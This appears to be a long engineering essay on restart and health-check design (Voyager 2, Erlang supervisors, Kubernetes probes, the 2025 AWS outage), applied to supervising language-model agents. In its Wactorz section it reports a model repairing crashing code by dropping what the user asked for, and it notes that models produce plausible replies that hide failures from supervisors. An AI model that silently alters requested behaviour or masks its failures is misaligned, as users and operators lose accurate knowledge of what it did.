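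Commands were hard to get through because, according to Ludwig and Taylor, a capacitor in the spare receiver had failed earlier without anyone noticing. It was part of the circuit that follows changes in the frequency of the incoming signal, which shifts during every session, mainly because the Earth's rotation moves the transmitting antenna. The controllers eventually got a command through and returned to the main receiver, but it soon failed too, and nobody could command Voyager 2. Seven days later the timer ran out again, and the software switched back to the damaged spare, which has been the only working receiver ever since.

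The first switch appears to have been a false alarm, and the best evidence for this is the order of events. In Ludwig and Taylor's account, the main receiver failed only after controllers had returned to it, so it was probably still working when the timer first ran out. Ludwig and Taylor confirm the date of the switch and say that ground errors can cause such a switch, but they do not say that one did so in 1978. AmericaSpace reports the missing command but does not show why it was missing.

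The false alarm caused neither defect. The spare's capacitor had already failed, and NASA's *Receiver 1 Power Converter Failure on Voyager 2 (1978)* (1996) attributes the main receiver's failure to overlong screws that brought conductive parts into contact with poorly insulated areas. The main receiver might have failed later anyway. But the procedure relied on a spare whose condition nobody knew. Regular tests could have revealed the bad capacitor, although each test would have required switching receivers.

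The second switch was a correct alarm and saved the mission, because without it controllers would have lost the ability to command Voyager 2 before the spacecraft reached Jupiter. They still had to wait seven days for the switch. A shorter limit would have shortened the wait, but controllers would then have had to send commands more often, with more chances to miss one.

The damage to the spare has complicated every command since. A healthy Voyager receiver can follow a signal across a range of about 100 kHz, but the damaged one accepts only signals within about 100 Hz of a particular frequency. That frequency moves by about 100 Hz whenever the receiver's temperature changes by a quarter of a degree. More than three decades later, Ludwig and Taylor described the routine that this requires:

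- About twice a week, controllers sweep a signal across the likely range and see from the spacecraft's data when reception was strongest. They then work out which frequency they were sending at that moment, allowing for the signal's travel time.
- During each command session, the ground station continually adjusts its frequency to cancel the effect of relative motion.
- After any change on board that affects the temperature, controllers may send no commands for up to three days.

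Voyager 2 still flew past Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. Murray, who was JPL's director at the time of the launch, wrote in *Voyager and the Grandest Tour Ever* (1989) that onboard autonomy almost disabled the spacecraft at launch but later enabled it to explore Uranus and Neptune.

Voyager 2 also resets its antenna's direction on a schedule, whether or not it has detected a failure. In 2023 controllers sent commands that accidentally turned the antenna two degrees away from Earth, which cut off communication in both directions. The next reset was already due in October, as Space.com reported in *NASA's interstellar Voyager 2 probe suffers a communication breakdown*. A scheduled reset cannot raise a false alarm, but a spacecraft that loses contact just after one may have to wait months for the next.

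## Erlang supervisors and restart limits

Erlang, a programming language from the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, divides a program into many small processes, and supervisors restart only the ones that fail. A spacecraft's watchdog, by contrast, restarts the whole computer even if only one task has failed, which in a telephone exchange would cut off every caller. Erlang's supervisors also count restarts and eventually respond differently if a fault keeps coming back.

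### Why an Erlang process should crash

*Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (Armstrong, 2003), a doctoral thesis by one of Erlang's inventors, gives the fullest account of the design. Joe Armstrong started work on what became Erlang at Ericsson's computer science laboratory in 1986. A telephone exchange handles tens of thousands of calls at once and has to keep running for years, even during repairs and upgrades. Its software has millions of lines of code, and Armstrong assumed that some errors would survive any amount of testing. A second computer protects against broken hardware, but as Armstrong wrote on the Erlang mailing list, replicating faulty software doesn't help.

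His remedy was to isolate the faults. Erlang processes share no memory and communicate only by messages, so an error in one cannot corrupt another's data. But a process that uses too much memory or processor time can still slow down the others.

Armstrong also told programmers to let a process crash when it meets a situation its specification does not cover. In his example, a program translates the instructions "load" and "store" into the codes 1 and 2, and then receives "jump". Any code the programmer added to handle "jump" would be a guess. Without that code, the process crashes and the error log records the input that caused it. If the programmer knows how to handle a problem, such as a missing file, the program should handle it.

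When an Erlang process fails, a different process handles the failure. This keeps repair code out of the code that does the work, and it still works when a whole computer dies, if the other process runs on a different one. Erlang programmers therefore separate workers, which do the job, from supervisors, which handle the workers' failures.

Restarting a worker helps only if the fault does not return at once. Armstrong expected that it usually would not, based on Jim Gray's 1985 description of the fault-tolerant Tandem computers. Most hardware faults were transient, and Gray conjectured that most faults in production software were too, so a program that returned to its initial state and retried the failed operation would usually succeed.

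### Links and exit signals

A supervisor detects a crash through a link, a two-way connection between processes. According to *Processes*, in the official Erlang/OTP documentation, when a process ends, each process linked to it receives an exit signal that includes the reason. (OTP, the Open Telecom Platform, is the set of libraries that comes with Erlang.) By default, a process that receives an abnormal reason also ends, so processes that depend on each other end together. A supervisor instead "traps" exits, which turns the signal into an ordinary message it can act on.

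On a single machine, the runtime system, the program that runs all the Erlang processes, keeps working when one of them dies and can signal the supervisor, so the supervisor does not need a timeout to detect the crash. The signal goes out only after the dead process has released resources such as its registered name, so a replacement can take the name over.

A supervisor cannot always tell whether a process on another machine has died. If the network connection breaks, the runtime system on the supervisor's side produces an exit signal with the reason "noconnection", even though the process may still be running. If the supervisor then starts a replacement, two copies may be running at once.

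### What a supervisor restarts

Each supervisor has a list of children, which may be workers or other supervisors, and starts them in order. Suppose an agent service has three: a process that holds a connection to a sandbox, a process that keeps a web browser open in that sandbox, and a process that runs the harness. If the browser process crashes, the result depends on the supervisor's restart strategy:

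- Under "one for one", the default, the supervisor restarts only the browser process. The harness continues, but the pages it had open are gone.
- Under "one for all", the supervisor stops the other two processes and then restarts all three.
- Under "rest for one", it stops the harness, which started after the browser, and restarts both. The sandbox connection stays open.

"One for one" suits children that work independently. "Rest for one" suits a chain in which each child relies on those before it.

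Each child also has a restart type, which determines whether the supervisor restarts it after it ends. The supervisor always restarts a permanent child, restarts a transient child only after an abnormal exit, and never restarts a temporary child, even if the supervisor stopped it because a sibling crashed. An agent run that should end when its task is complete is best listed as transient. The default is permanent, which would make the supervisor restart the stock agent as soon as it had ordered the parts.

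A program can also add children while running, for example one for each new task. According to *Supervisor Behaviour*, the official Erlang/OTP guide, a supervisor that dies and restarts loses all children added this way. An operator who starts agent runs on demand therefore needs a separate record of them.

### Stopping children in order

A supervisor stops its children in reverse start order, so that no child loses something it depends on while still running. It sends each child an exit signal with the reason "shutdown" and waits, by default for 5 seconds if the child is a worker. If the child has not ended by then, the supervisor sends a "kill" signal, which no process can trap.

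The wait gives a worker time to save data or close files, but only if the worker traps exits. Otherwise the first signal ends it immediately. If the child is itself a supervisor, the default is to wait indefinitely, because that supervisor has to stop its own children first. A programmer can also give a worker unlimited time, but if its clean-up code hangs, the whole tree cannot shut down. According to the Erlang/OTP documentation, a supervisor is also unresponsive to other requests while it waits for a child to stop.

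Five seconds is short for an agent, since a single model call can take minutes. Clean-up that has to finish within the limit should therefore be ordinary harness code that doesn't call the model. Erlang programs can also call routines written in other languages. The runtime system cannot stop certain long-running ones, so they continue even after a forced kill has officially ended the process.

### Restart intensity and period

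If a child crashed every time it started, a supervisor without a limit would restart it forever. Each supervisor therefore has an intensity, the number of restarts it allows, and a period, the time over which it counts them. The defaults are one restart and 5 seconds. The supervisor restarts the child after the first crash, but if another restart is needed within 5 seconds, it stops all its children and then itself.

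The intensity and period together determine how large a burst of crashes the supervisor tolerates and how fast a child can keep crashing without reaching the limit. With an intensity of 5 and a period of 30 seconds, the supervisor stops restarting children at the sixth crash in 30 seconds. A child that crashes at regular intervals reaches that limit only if its crashes are about 6 seconds apart or less (30 / 5).

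| Intensity and period | Burst of restarts allowed | Longest regular interval between crashes at which the supervisor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 s (default) | 1 | 5 s |
| 1 in 6 s | 1 | 6 s |
| 5 in 30 s | 5 | 6 s |
| 10 in 1 s | 10 | 0.1 s |
| 5 in 1,000 s | 5 | 200 s |
| 5 in 3,600 s | 5 | 12 min |

The Erlang/OTP guide warns against several restart limits. A limit of one restart in 6 seconds permits the same long-run rate as five in 30 seconds, but it doesn't allow two attempts in quick succession. A limit of ten in one second lets a child crash almost ten times a second indefinitely, filling the logs. With a limit of five in an hour, the supervisor may shut down after a single crash because it still counts an unrelated burst from almost an hour earlier, so the guide suggests a period of 5 or 10 minutes.

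That advice suits processes that fail soon after they start, but an agent may work for ten minutes before it reaches the step that crashes it. A supervisor that allows five restarts in ten minutes would restart such an agent forever, because no more than one or two crashes would fall within that period. Armstrong's own example, five restarts in 1,000 seconds, would also fail to stop it. A limit of five restarts in an hour would stop the agent at the sixth crash, though it would be a poor choice for a telephone switch.

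### How failure moves up the tree

When a supervisor reaches its restart limit and shuts down, the supervisor above it handles the exit as it would any other child's. It restarts the failed supervisor, which starts its own children afresh, or it shuts down too if it has reached its own limit. Each step up the tree restarts a larger part of the program, in case the cause lies outside the process that crashed. If the top supervisor shuts down, the application ends, and depending on its settings the whole runtime system may end too. Something outside Erlang, such as a cluster manager, then has to start it again.

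The limits at successive levels multiply. The guide's example has two levels that each allow 10 restarts, so a child that keeps crashing restarts about 10 × 10 = 100 times before the application stops. The exact count is slightly higher, because the lower supervisor starts the child once and restarts it 10 times before terminating, which makes 11 starts. The upper supervisor restarts the lower one 10 times, so the child starts 11 × 11 = 121 times in all. The guide recommends allowing at most three restarts at the top, which reduces the total to 4 × 11 = 44 starts.

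These totals apply only if the crashes come fast enough to reach the limit at every level. With the default settings and three levels of supervisors, a child that crashes right after starting runs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times before the application stops. But if the child takes 2 seconds to crash, the lowest supervisor shuts down every 4 seconds and the middle one every 8 seconds. One failure every 8 seconds is within the top supervisor's limit of one restart in 5 seconds, so it keeps restarting the branch indefinitely.

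Escalation can also fail silently. A supervisor that reaches its limit exits with the reason "shutdown", which counts as a normal exit. If its parent supervisor lists it as a transient child, the parent will not restart it, and that part of the program stays down while the rest keeps running.

Experience at Ericsson suggests that wider restarts achieve little. Wiger, the chief software architect of the company's AXD301 switch, found that restarting a failed process with the same arguments often worked, but when it did not, restarting the level above generally did not help either. Armstrong reports that this is why the switch's supervision trees were flat. He had also imagined supervisors falling back to a simpler task if the original one kept failing, but the switch only partly used this idea. This evidence suggests that a restart limit is useful mainly because it ends futile attempts and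 makes the fault visible.

### Detecting a hang

Exit signals go out only when a process ends, so a supervisor does nothing about a process that is stuck in an endless loop or waiting for a message that will never come. Using the runtime system to check whether the process is alive doesn't help, because the check doesn't involve the stuck code.

The usual remedy is to turn the hang into a crash. Erlang's instruction for receiving a message accepts a time limit. Armstrong's sample web server, for example, closes a connection after 10 seconds without a request. He also advised programmers to set a time limit for certain functions and raise an error if they exceed it.

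A loop that never reaches such a check needs a separate watcher, which sends the worker an ordinary message that only the worker's own code can answer. If no answer arrives in time, the watcher sends the untrappable "kill" signal. The worker then ends with the reason "killed", which counts as abnormal, so the supervisor restarts it if it is permanent or transient. Supervisors detect crashes almost without error, but detecting a hang still requires a timeout, which risks killing a run that is only slow.

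### The AXD301's nine nines

Erlang's admirers often cite the AXD301, an Ericsson switch for telephone and data traffic, as proof that the method works. Ericsson delivered the first one in 1998. Its software contained over 1.1 million lines of Erlang. An answer to Ning's (2011) Stack Overflow question quotes Armstrong as saying that the AXD301 "has achieved" a reliability of 99.9999999%, or nine nines.

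That would be about 32 milliseconds of downtime a year. A switch running continuously from 1998 until Armstrong finished his thesis in 2003 could have been down for no more than about 0.16 seconds in total. A one-second outage would use up the allowance for almost 32 years. The same answer spreads the figure over 20 years, but the first switch was only 13 years old in 2011.

Armstrong was more careful in his thesis. He wrote that his only information on long-term stability came from a PowerPoint presentation, which claimed the figure for one major customer's 11-node system, and that nobody had documented how it was obtained. He had hoped to find records of crashes and recoveries in the log files, but there were none, and the engineers he asked told him that of course the system worked. *Unpacking Elixir* (2023), by Underjord, a consultancy that works with a related language, calls the claim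 debatable but still regards Erlang's record as strong. The switch also had duplicated hardware, so even a reliable figure would not show how much the supervisors contributed.

Two trouble reports in the thesis are better evidence, but only that some crashes left traffic undisturbed. In a test in April 2002, part of the software that dispatches messages crashed repeatedly while traffic continued normally. In May 2003, a process that collected performance measurements crashed because its code had no case for a particular pair of inputs. The measurement failed, but Ericsson classed the fault as minor, with no disturbance to traffic. The crash reports stopped when someone turned the measurements off. Isolation, rather than restarting, appears to have protected the calls in the 2003 case, since a restarted process would have crashed again on the same inputs.

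### Restarting a language-model agent

Telephone calls suit restarts unusually well because a crash destroys only a little work, which is easy to repeat. Setting up a call on the AXD301 took a few milliseconds. If the system crashed during that time, it lost the call and the caller's equipment tried again. Once the call was connected, the switch stored all the data it needed about the call in a record of about 1 kilobyte and copied the record to a backup machine.

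An agent's run can include hours of model calls, along with actions in the outside world that it should not repeat. Restarting the agent still makes sense if the failure had a temporary cause, such as an outage at the model provider or an overloaded machine hosting the sandbox. The model may also take a different path on the second attempt, because its output usually varies between calls.

Both keeping and discarding the record of the run so far can cause problems after a restart. Suppose a supplier sends the stock agent a price list so long that the record exceeds the model's input limit, and the harness crashes when the provider rejects the request. If the restarted harness loads the same record, it sends the same request and crashes again. If it starts with an empty record, it loses the information that it has already ordered half the parts.

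Gray's argument depends on returning the program to its initial state, but most of the state an agent would lose is its work so far. In one of Armstrong's examples, a process stores the value 1 under the name "a" and then crashes on a faulty request. Its supervisor restarts it, but the next request for "a" returns an error because the value was only in the crashed process's memory. Agents need a restart that discards only some of their state, such as one from the last saved step known to be good, which durable workflow systems provide.

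Letting a process crash also assumes that it will crash when something is wrong. Armstrong complained that programmers facing a gap in a specification tend to fill it with "creative guess-work". A language model does much the same when it gets an unexpected tool result, usually producing a plausible reply so that the run continues. The harness can crash when a tool call has the wrong format or refers to a file that does not exist. It has no comparable test for a well-formed call that is a bad idea, so the supervisor is never notified.

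### Wactorz

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) applies Erlang's ideas to software that a language model writes. A user might ask the open-source system to turn on a lamp whenever a camera detects a person. A model writes Python programs for the task, and Wactorz keeps them running for months. The paper calls these programs agents, although many never use a model once running. The results are therefore more relevant to restarting code that a model wrote than to restarting a model in the middle of a task.

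In Wactorz, a supervisor restarts only the agent that crashed, as under "one for one", and the agent reloads its saved data. Wactorz also handles hangs, which Erlang's supervisors do not. Each agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, its main processing function has a time limit, and a monitor restarts agents that have problems. If an agent's code fails to compile, the monitor reports the failure to the user instead of restarting the agent, since the same code would fail again. If the code runs but repeatedly raises errors, Wactorz sends the code and the error report to the model for repair.

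The published evaluation is a single recorded demonstration, which took less than four minutes and cost $0.13 in model calls. The user asked for an agent that counted the people a camera detected, saved the running total, and divided it by zero once it reached 10. When the total reached 10, the agent failed three times in four seconds. The model rewrote the code without the division, and the count continued to 11 and 12 while a separate agent kept operating a lamp.

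A restart alone would not have fixed this fault. The agent would have divided by zero at the next detection if it kept its saved total of 10, or lost the count and failed again on reaching 10 if it did not. The repair worked because it changed the program, but it also removed something the user had explicitly asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge that "a repair restores liveness, not intent". They report no systematic measurements of how often repairs succeed, so their broader claim that supervision makes model-written code safe enough to run unattended has little support so far.

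Wactorz also lacks much of the isolation that Erlang relies on. All the agents on a machine run inside one operating-system process with the same privileges, and many take turns in a single loop. An agent that doesn't give up its turn could block the others, and possibly the supervisor. On remote machines, Wactorz runs under the operating system's service manager, with a watchdog that could detect such a failure from outside the process.

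### Giving up or trying forever

Wactorz differs most from Erlang in that its supervisor keeps restarting an agent no matter how many times it crashes. It waits longer before each restart, first for minutes and eventually for up to an hour. Kasnesis and colleagues reason that an outage in one of the agent's dependencies usually ends, whereas an agent that the supervisor had stopped restarting would stay down until somebody noticed.

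Increasing the delay between restarts works better for outages. Suppose a model provider is down for ten minutes and an agent crashes as soon as it fails to connect. Erlang supervisors have no setting for a delay between restarts, so three levels of them with the default limits would use up all eight starts almost immediately and stop the whole application. If the supervisor waited one second before the first restart and doubled the wait each time, the tenth restart would come after about 17 minutes and succeed. The agent would be down about seven minutes longer than the provider, but nobody would have to intervene.

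Erlang's rule is better for permanent faults. Under Wactorz's longest delay, an agent with a bug that neither a restart nor the model can fix would restart 24 times a day. If it crashes just after sending an order, it could send 24 orders a day. An Erlang supervisor with a suitable period would stop it after a few restarts, though somebody would still have to notice that it had stopped.

A supervisor can combine the two rules by retrying with growing delays when the error points to an outage, such as a refused connection, and stopping when the same step fails with the same error while everything it depends on is working. In either case it should alert a person after a set number of failures, because an agent that crashes once an hour is easy to overlook. Retrying forever is reasonable for an agent that switches on a lamp, since repeating that action does no harm, but an agent that buys parts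 should stop until someone has checked which orders went through.

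## Kubernetes health checks and unreachable machines

When an Erlang program's top supervisor stops trying to restart failed processes, something outside the program has to restart the whole program. In many data centres this is Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across many machines. An operator declares which programs should run and how many copies of each. Kubernetes repeatedly compares this declaration with what is running, and starts or stops copies until the two match.

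Each program runs in a container, an isolated package that includes the files it needs. A pod is one or more containers that run together on one machine. On every machine, a program called the kubelet starts the containers, checks them and restarts those that fail. A central set of programs, the control plane, assigns pods to machines and monitors the machines. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, a pod never moves to another machine. If its machine fails, Kubernetes eventually deletes the pod and may replace it with a near-identical one on another machine.

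### Restarts after a crash

The kubelet runs on the same machine as the container, so, like an Erlang supervisor, it can detect a crash without a timeout. The pod's restart policy determines whether the kubelet then restarts the container. "Always", the default, resembles Erlang's permanent children, "OnFailure" its transient ones and "Never" its temporary ones.

The kubelet restarts the container immediately after the first crash. It waits 10 seconds before the next restart, then doubles the delay each time, up to 5 minutes. Under the "Always" restart policy it keeps trying indefinitely, and a sample listing in the Kubernetes documentation includes a pod with 200 restarts in two days and nine hours. The delay resets once a container has run for 10 minutes without a problem. An agent that always crashes at a step it reaches after 12 minutes would therefore restart almost immediately every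 time, or about 120 times a day.

In recent versions, the operator can also configure the kubelet not to restart a container after certain exit codes, the numbers a program returns when it ends. This prevents restarts after errors that a restart won't fix. But according to the documentation, Kubernetes may lose track of its state and rerun a container despite such a rule, so an agent could still place an order twice.

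### Startup, readiness and liveness checks

A container can also hang without crashing, or be running but not yet able to work. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three health checks for these cases:

- The startup check tests whether the program has finished starting. The other two checks do not begin until it passes. If it keeps failing, the kubelet kills the container.
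- The readiness check tests whether the program should receive work. If it fails, Kubernetes stops sending requests to the pod but leaves it running.
- The liveness check tests whether the program needs a restart. If it fails, the kubelet kills the container and the restart policy applies.

All three checks are optional, and the kubelet treats a missing check as passed. So a stalled harness with no liveness check can stay stalled indefinitely.

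By default, the kubelet runs each check every 10 seconds, allows 1 second for an answer and acts after three failures in a row. It can run a command inside the container or send a network request. For a web request, any status code from 200 to 399 counts as a pass. The kubelet can also test whether a network port is open, but this is weaker because the operating system usually accepts the connection even if the program behind it has hung.

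A program that takes minutes to start would fail its liveness check before it was ready. The startup check gives it more time without making the liveness check slower later. In an example from Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes*, the startup check allows 30 failures at 10-second intervals, or 300 seconds. An agent's harness could use that time to download a large code repository. Many watchdog timers also delay their countdown after a restart to allow for a slow startup.

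### From termination request to forced kill

The kubelet gives a container time to shut down before killing it. It first runs the clean-up command, if the operator has defined one, and then sends the program a TERM signal, which the program can catch to save its work. If the program is still running when the grace period ends, 30 seconds by default, the kubelet sends a KILL signal, which no program can catch. The clean-up command's running time counts towards the grace period, although a command still running at the end gets two more seconds.

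The operator can lengthen the grace period to let an agent finish a model call, but a hung harness would then also take longer to shut down. Kubernetes allows a separate grace period after a failed liveness check. In the documentation's example, a pod gets an hour for ordinary shutdowns but only 60 seconds after a failed check. With these settings, an agent could finish a long step before planned maintenance, and a stalled one would still restart fairly soon.

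### A four-minute tool call

Suppose an agent's harness does everything in one thread, including answering the kubelet's checks. It passes a liveness check and then starts a tool call that takes four minutes. With the default settings, the following happens:

| Time since the call began | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 s | First check fails after 1 second without an answer |
| 21 s | Second check fails |
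| 31 s | Third check fails, and the kubelet sends TERM |
| 61 s | Grace period ends, and the kubelet sends KILL |
| 240 s | The tool call would have finished |

If the call begins just before a check, each failure comes 10 seconds earlier, so TERM arrives 21 to 31 seconds after the call begins, depending on the timing, and KILL arrives after 51 to 61 seconds. The kubelet kills the container at the third failure, two intervals after the first, as an event log in the Kubernetes documentation shows. The 30-second grace period may not help, because the blocked thread may also be the one that handles TERM.

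The replacement can have the same problem if it resumes at the same tool call. The kubelet kills it after about another minute, and the delay between attempts grows to 5 minutes. The agent then makes about ten attempts an hour and never finishes. If the call sends a newsletter to 4,000 customers at 1,000 a minute, and each attempt starts from the top of the list, roughly the first 1,000 customers would get about ten copies an hour.

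Much shorter freezes have caused similar restarts. Basedash's *what was killing our healthy kubernetes pods* describes worker programs that handled all their tasks in a single loop. The pods that kept restarting had frozen for several seconds at a time, several times a day, and the event log showed that their liveness checks had timed out. A pod with similar processor use, memory use and number of requests, but no serious freezes, kept running. The longest recorded freeze lasted about 8.9 seconds. Under the default settings, it could have caused only one failed check, so either Basedash used stricter settings or it failed to record some longer freezes.

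### What each remedy can no longer detect

An operator can protect the four-minute call in several ways, and most of them make a real hang harder to detect:

| Liveness setup | Four-minute call | Harness that hangs permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Kubelet kills it | TERM after 21–31 s |
| Separate thread answers the checks | Survives | No restart while that thread keeps answering |
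| 30 failures allowed instead of 3 | Survives | TERM after 291–301 s |
| Readiness check only | Survives | No new requests after 21–31 s, but no restart |

A health check answered by a separate thread has the same fault as a heartbeat sent by one, because it can succeed while the rest of the program is stalled. *Liveness Probes are Dangerous* (2019), written mostly for developers at the online retailer Zalando, describes this problem in web servers, where a check on its own port can keep passing when every thread that serves customers is busy.

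A higher failure limit keeps the check tied to the agent's work, but the operator has to know how long a working agent can go without responding. With checks every 10 seconds, 25 is the lowest limit that always lets a 240-second call finish, with only a second to spare. A limit of 30 would still cut off a six-minute call. The documentation and *Liveness Probes are Dangerous* both suggest using the same test for readiness and liveness, with a higher failure limit for liveness, so that a struggling pod stops receiving requests well before the kubelet kills it. The example in *Liveness Probes are Dangerous* allows ten failures before a restart, which would still end the four-minute call after about 100 seconds.

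A readiness check suits a web service that is temporarily busy, because other copies can take its requests. However, the check controls only the requests that Kubernetes directs to the pod. If an agent fetches its own tasks from a queue, failing the check doesn't stop it from taking more.

It works better if the main thread records a deadline before each step, for example five minutes for a slow tool and 20 seconds for a file search. A separate thread answers the kubelet's checks and reports a failure if the current deadline has passed. The four-minute call can then finish, and a hung file search triggers a restart within about 50 seconds. This still depends on well-chosen deadlines, and it doesn't detect an agent that loops without progress but finishes each step on time.

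The harness can also turn a hang into a crash, as Erlang programs do, by putting a time limit on each tool call. According to Kubernetes guidance, a program that reliably crashes when it becomes unhealthy may not need a liveness check. Without that check, however, a hang in code that has no time limit would go undetected.

### How restarts spread under load

The Kubernetes documentation warns that badly designed liveness checks can cause cascading failures. Suppose ten copies of a service can each answer 100 requests a second, and 950 requests arrive each second, or 95 per copy. One copy slows down, fails three checks and restarts. The other nine now receive about 106 each, more than they can handle. They respond more slowly to requests and checks alike, and more copies restart. Each restart removes capacity for as long as the program takes to start, so a brief overload can bring down the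 whole service.

A Kubernetes setting limits how many copies of a program may be stopped at once for planned maintenance. According to *Liveness Probes are Dangerous*, restarts after failed liveness checks ignore this limit. Each kubelet restarts its own containers without checking how many other copies have just restarted.

Friedman (2023), in *Containers health check mechanism crashes when application is over-loaded with requests*, describes how a batch of requests overloaded one of his team's services and all its pods crashed. He writes that the health checks did not work under such load and made the situation worse.

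Health checks that test other systems can fail on every copy of a service at once. *How to Handle Kubernetes Health Checks* (Ivanov, 2022) describes an outage at the delivery company DoorDash on Black Friday, one of its busy days. Many pods of a critical service failed their readiness checks, so Kubernetes stopped sending them requests, which soon overloaded the remaining pods. Engineers restored the service by turning the checks off.

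DoorDash's engineers later traced the failures to a slow Redis data store. The service used it only in old code due for removal, but the software framework's standard health check tested it anyway. When the engineers delayed every call to Redis by one second, the check's time limit, the checks failed in much the same way. The cause had been hard to find because the company's request traces and application logs left out health checks.

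The DoorDash outage involved readiness checks, which do not restart anything. Microsoft describes several incidents on its Azure cloud in which many pods using the same framework restarted within a short time, contributing to visible downtime. It warns against using the framework's combined check for liveness, because a problem in any one component can fail the check and restart many pods. Restarting pods cannot fix a slow database, and the restarted pods may all try to reconnect to it at once.

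Sources disagree about whether a readiness check should test other systems. The Kubernetes documentation suggests doing so when a program strictly depends on them, so that requests do not reach pods that can only return errors. *Liveness Probes are Dangerous* advises against it, because all the copies fail the check together when a shared dependency breaks, leaving no healthy copy to take the requests. The documentation's advice is useful when one copy has lost a connection that the others still have. The case against such tests is much stronger for liveness checks. If every agent's liveness check included the model provider, a half-minute provider outage could restart all the agents and discard their unsaved work.

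### Waiting for a silent machine

If a whole machine fails, its kubelet fails too, so the control plane has to detect this. According to Kubernetes' *Node Status*, each kubelet sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds by renewing a record in the control plane called a lease. The machine's pods do not stop when the lease lapses.

The control plane checks each machine's state every 5 seconds and marks a machine as "Unknown" if it has received no heartbeat for 50 seconds. It then waits another 5 minutes before starting to evict the machine's pods, according to Kubernetes' *Nodes*. Eviction therefore begins 350 to 355 seconds after the last heartbeat, compared with about half a minute for a failed liveness check. The long wait allows a short network fault to end before Kubernetes replaces programs that may be working normally.

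Kubernetes also evicts pods more slowly when many machines become unreachable together, as they would if a shared router failed. It normally evicts pods from at most one machine every 10 seconds. If at least 55% of the machines in a zone (a group that may share a network) are unhealthy, it slows to one machine every 100 seconds, or stops evicting if the cluster has 50 machines or fewer. In a zone of 100 machines with 60 unreachable, evicting the pods from all 60 would take about 100 minutes instead of 10, which gives engineers time to repair the network.

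If every machine in every zone is unhealthy, the control plane treats its own connection as the likely fault and evicts nothing. If all the machines in one zone are unhealthy while other zones are healthy, it evicts at the normal rate, because the healthy zones can take over the work. Liveness checks have no similar limit on simultaneous restarts. Unstable health checks contributed to the AWS outage of October 2025.

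### Two copies or none

A machine that stops sending heartbeats may have lost power, lost its connection to the control plane, or had its kubelet crash. Pods keep running while the kubelet is down. After a lost connection or a kubelet crash, the agent on the machine may still be calling its model and placing orders, but the control plane cannot detect this from the missing heartbeats.

When the control plane evicts a pod, it only records that the pod should stop, and the kubelet has to stop it. An older edition of the Kubernetes documentation says that pods due for deletion "may continue to run on the partitioned node" until communication returns.

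What happens next depends on how the operator has declared the program. A ReplicaSet keeps a set number of interchangeable copies running. It stops counting a pod as soon as the pod is due to shut down, so it creates a replacement even though the old copy may still be running. This is usually fine for a web server, but two copies of the stock agent could both order the same parts.

A StatefulSet runs programs whose copies each have a fixed name and their own storage, such as the members of a replicated database. According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, a StatefulSet allows at most one pod with a given name to run at a time, so it does not create a replacement while the old pod remains in the control plane's records. Two members with the same name could cause a "split brain", in which separate parts of the database accept conflicting changes and data is lost.

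Under this rule, the program may not run at all. A database with three members can usually continue with two, but HPE's *Recreate StatefulSet Pods on Another Node* points out that many StatefulSets have only one pod. If the stock agent runs as a single pod and its machine loses contact at 6 pm on Friday, the agent may be down until somebody deals with it at 9 am on Monday, 63 hours later. For an agent that waits three weeks for a delivery, this is probably better than a duplicate order. An agent that only answers employees' questions should be replaced within minutes, since a second copy would do little harm.

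### Before forcing a deletion

A StatefulSet can replace the pod once the control plane removes the old one from its records. This happens if the kubelet reconnects and confirms that it has stopped the pod, or if someone deletes the machine's record. When a cloud machine stops sending heartbeats, Kubernetes can automatically ask the provider whether the machine still exists and delete its record if it doesn't. The provider's answer is better evidence than missing heartbeats because it does not depend on the connection that may have failed.

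The operator can also force the deletion. Kubernetes then removes the pod's record without waiting for confirmation, and the StatefulSet can start a replacement immediately. The old pod may keep running indefinitely. The hosting company SysEleven notes in its manual that containers keep running on the broken machine, but that this most likely won't matter because the machine itself will be deleted.

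The Kubernetes documentation states that an operator who forces a pod's deletion is asserting that the pod will never again contact the other pods in its set. It recommends deleting a machine's record only after confirming that the machine is dead, for example switched off. Otherwise, it recommends repairing the network or waiting. HPE's manual also restricts forced deletion to pods known to have stopped, and warns that data may be corrupted if the machine is still running.

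If an agent's machine loses contact with the control plane and the other pods, it may still reach the internet, so the old copy of the agent could still send mail or place orders. The operator should switch the machine off or, if it is out of reach, revoke the old copy's passwords and keys. Storage that checks fencing tokens can refuse an outdated copy's writes, but a supplier's ordering system may have no such check. Before letting the replacement continue, the operator also needs to find out which orders the old copy has placed.

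## A delayed worker and expired leases in the AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies, lost its database service DynamoDB in northern Virginia. Other services in the region then failed too, and full recovery took more than 14 hours. Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of other sites and apps went down, according to Gergely, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*

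AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes three failures in software that managed other machines. A delayed worker overwrote newer data, leases on physical servers expired faster than a manager could renew them, and health checks took healthy machines out of service.

### How an old plan emptied DynamoDB's address

To use DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a machine. DynamoDB has hundreds of machines in each region, and AWS updates their DNS records automatically. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines and the share of traffic each should get. Three workers called Enactors, running in separate locations, each copy the latest plan into DNS, so updates continue if one fails.

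DynamoDB has several names in DNS, for example one for ordinary use and one for a newer type of internet address. An Enactor checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated the names one after another. Shortly before 11:48 pm Pacific time, the following happened:

1. One Enactor fell far behind while updating several of the names.
2. The Planner kept producing plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest to every name.
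3. The second Enactor started a clean-up process, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name and wrote its old plan over the newer one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but was now out of date.
5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and with it every address listed under that name.

Lookups still worked but returned no addresses, so programs could not open new connections through that name.

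Gergely complained that AWS had not explained why one Enactor was so slow. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, gave the reason in a conference talk later that year, and Kazuya posted an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors took turns by using a lock for each name, and an Enactor that found the lock taken waited and tried again. Normally all three failed to get a lock about equally often, but this one failed several times in a row and fell further behind with each wait.

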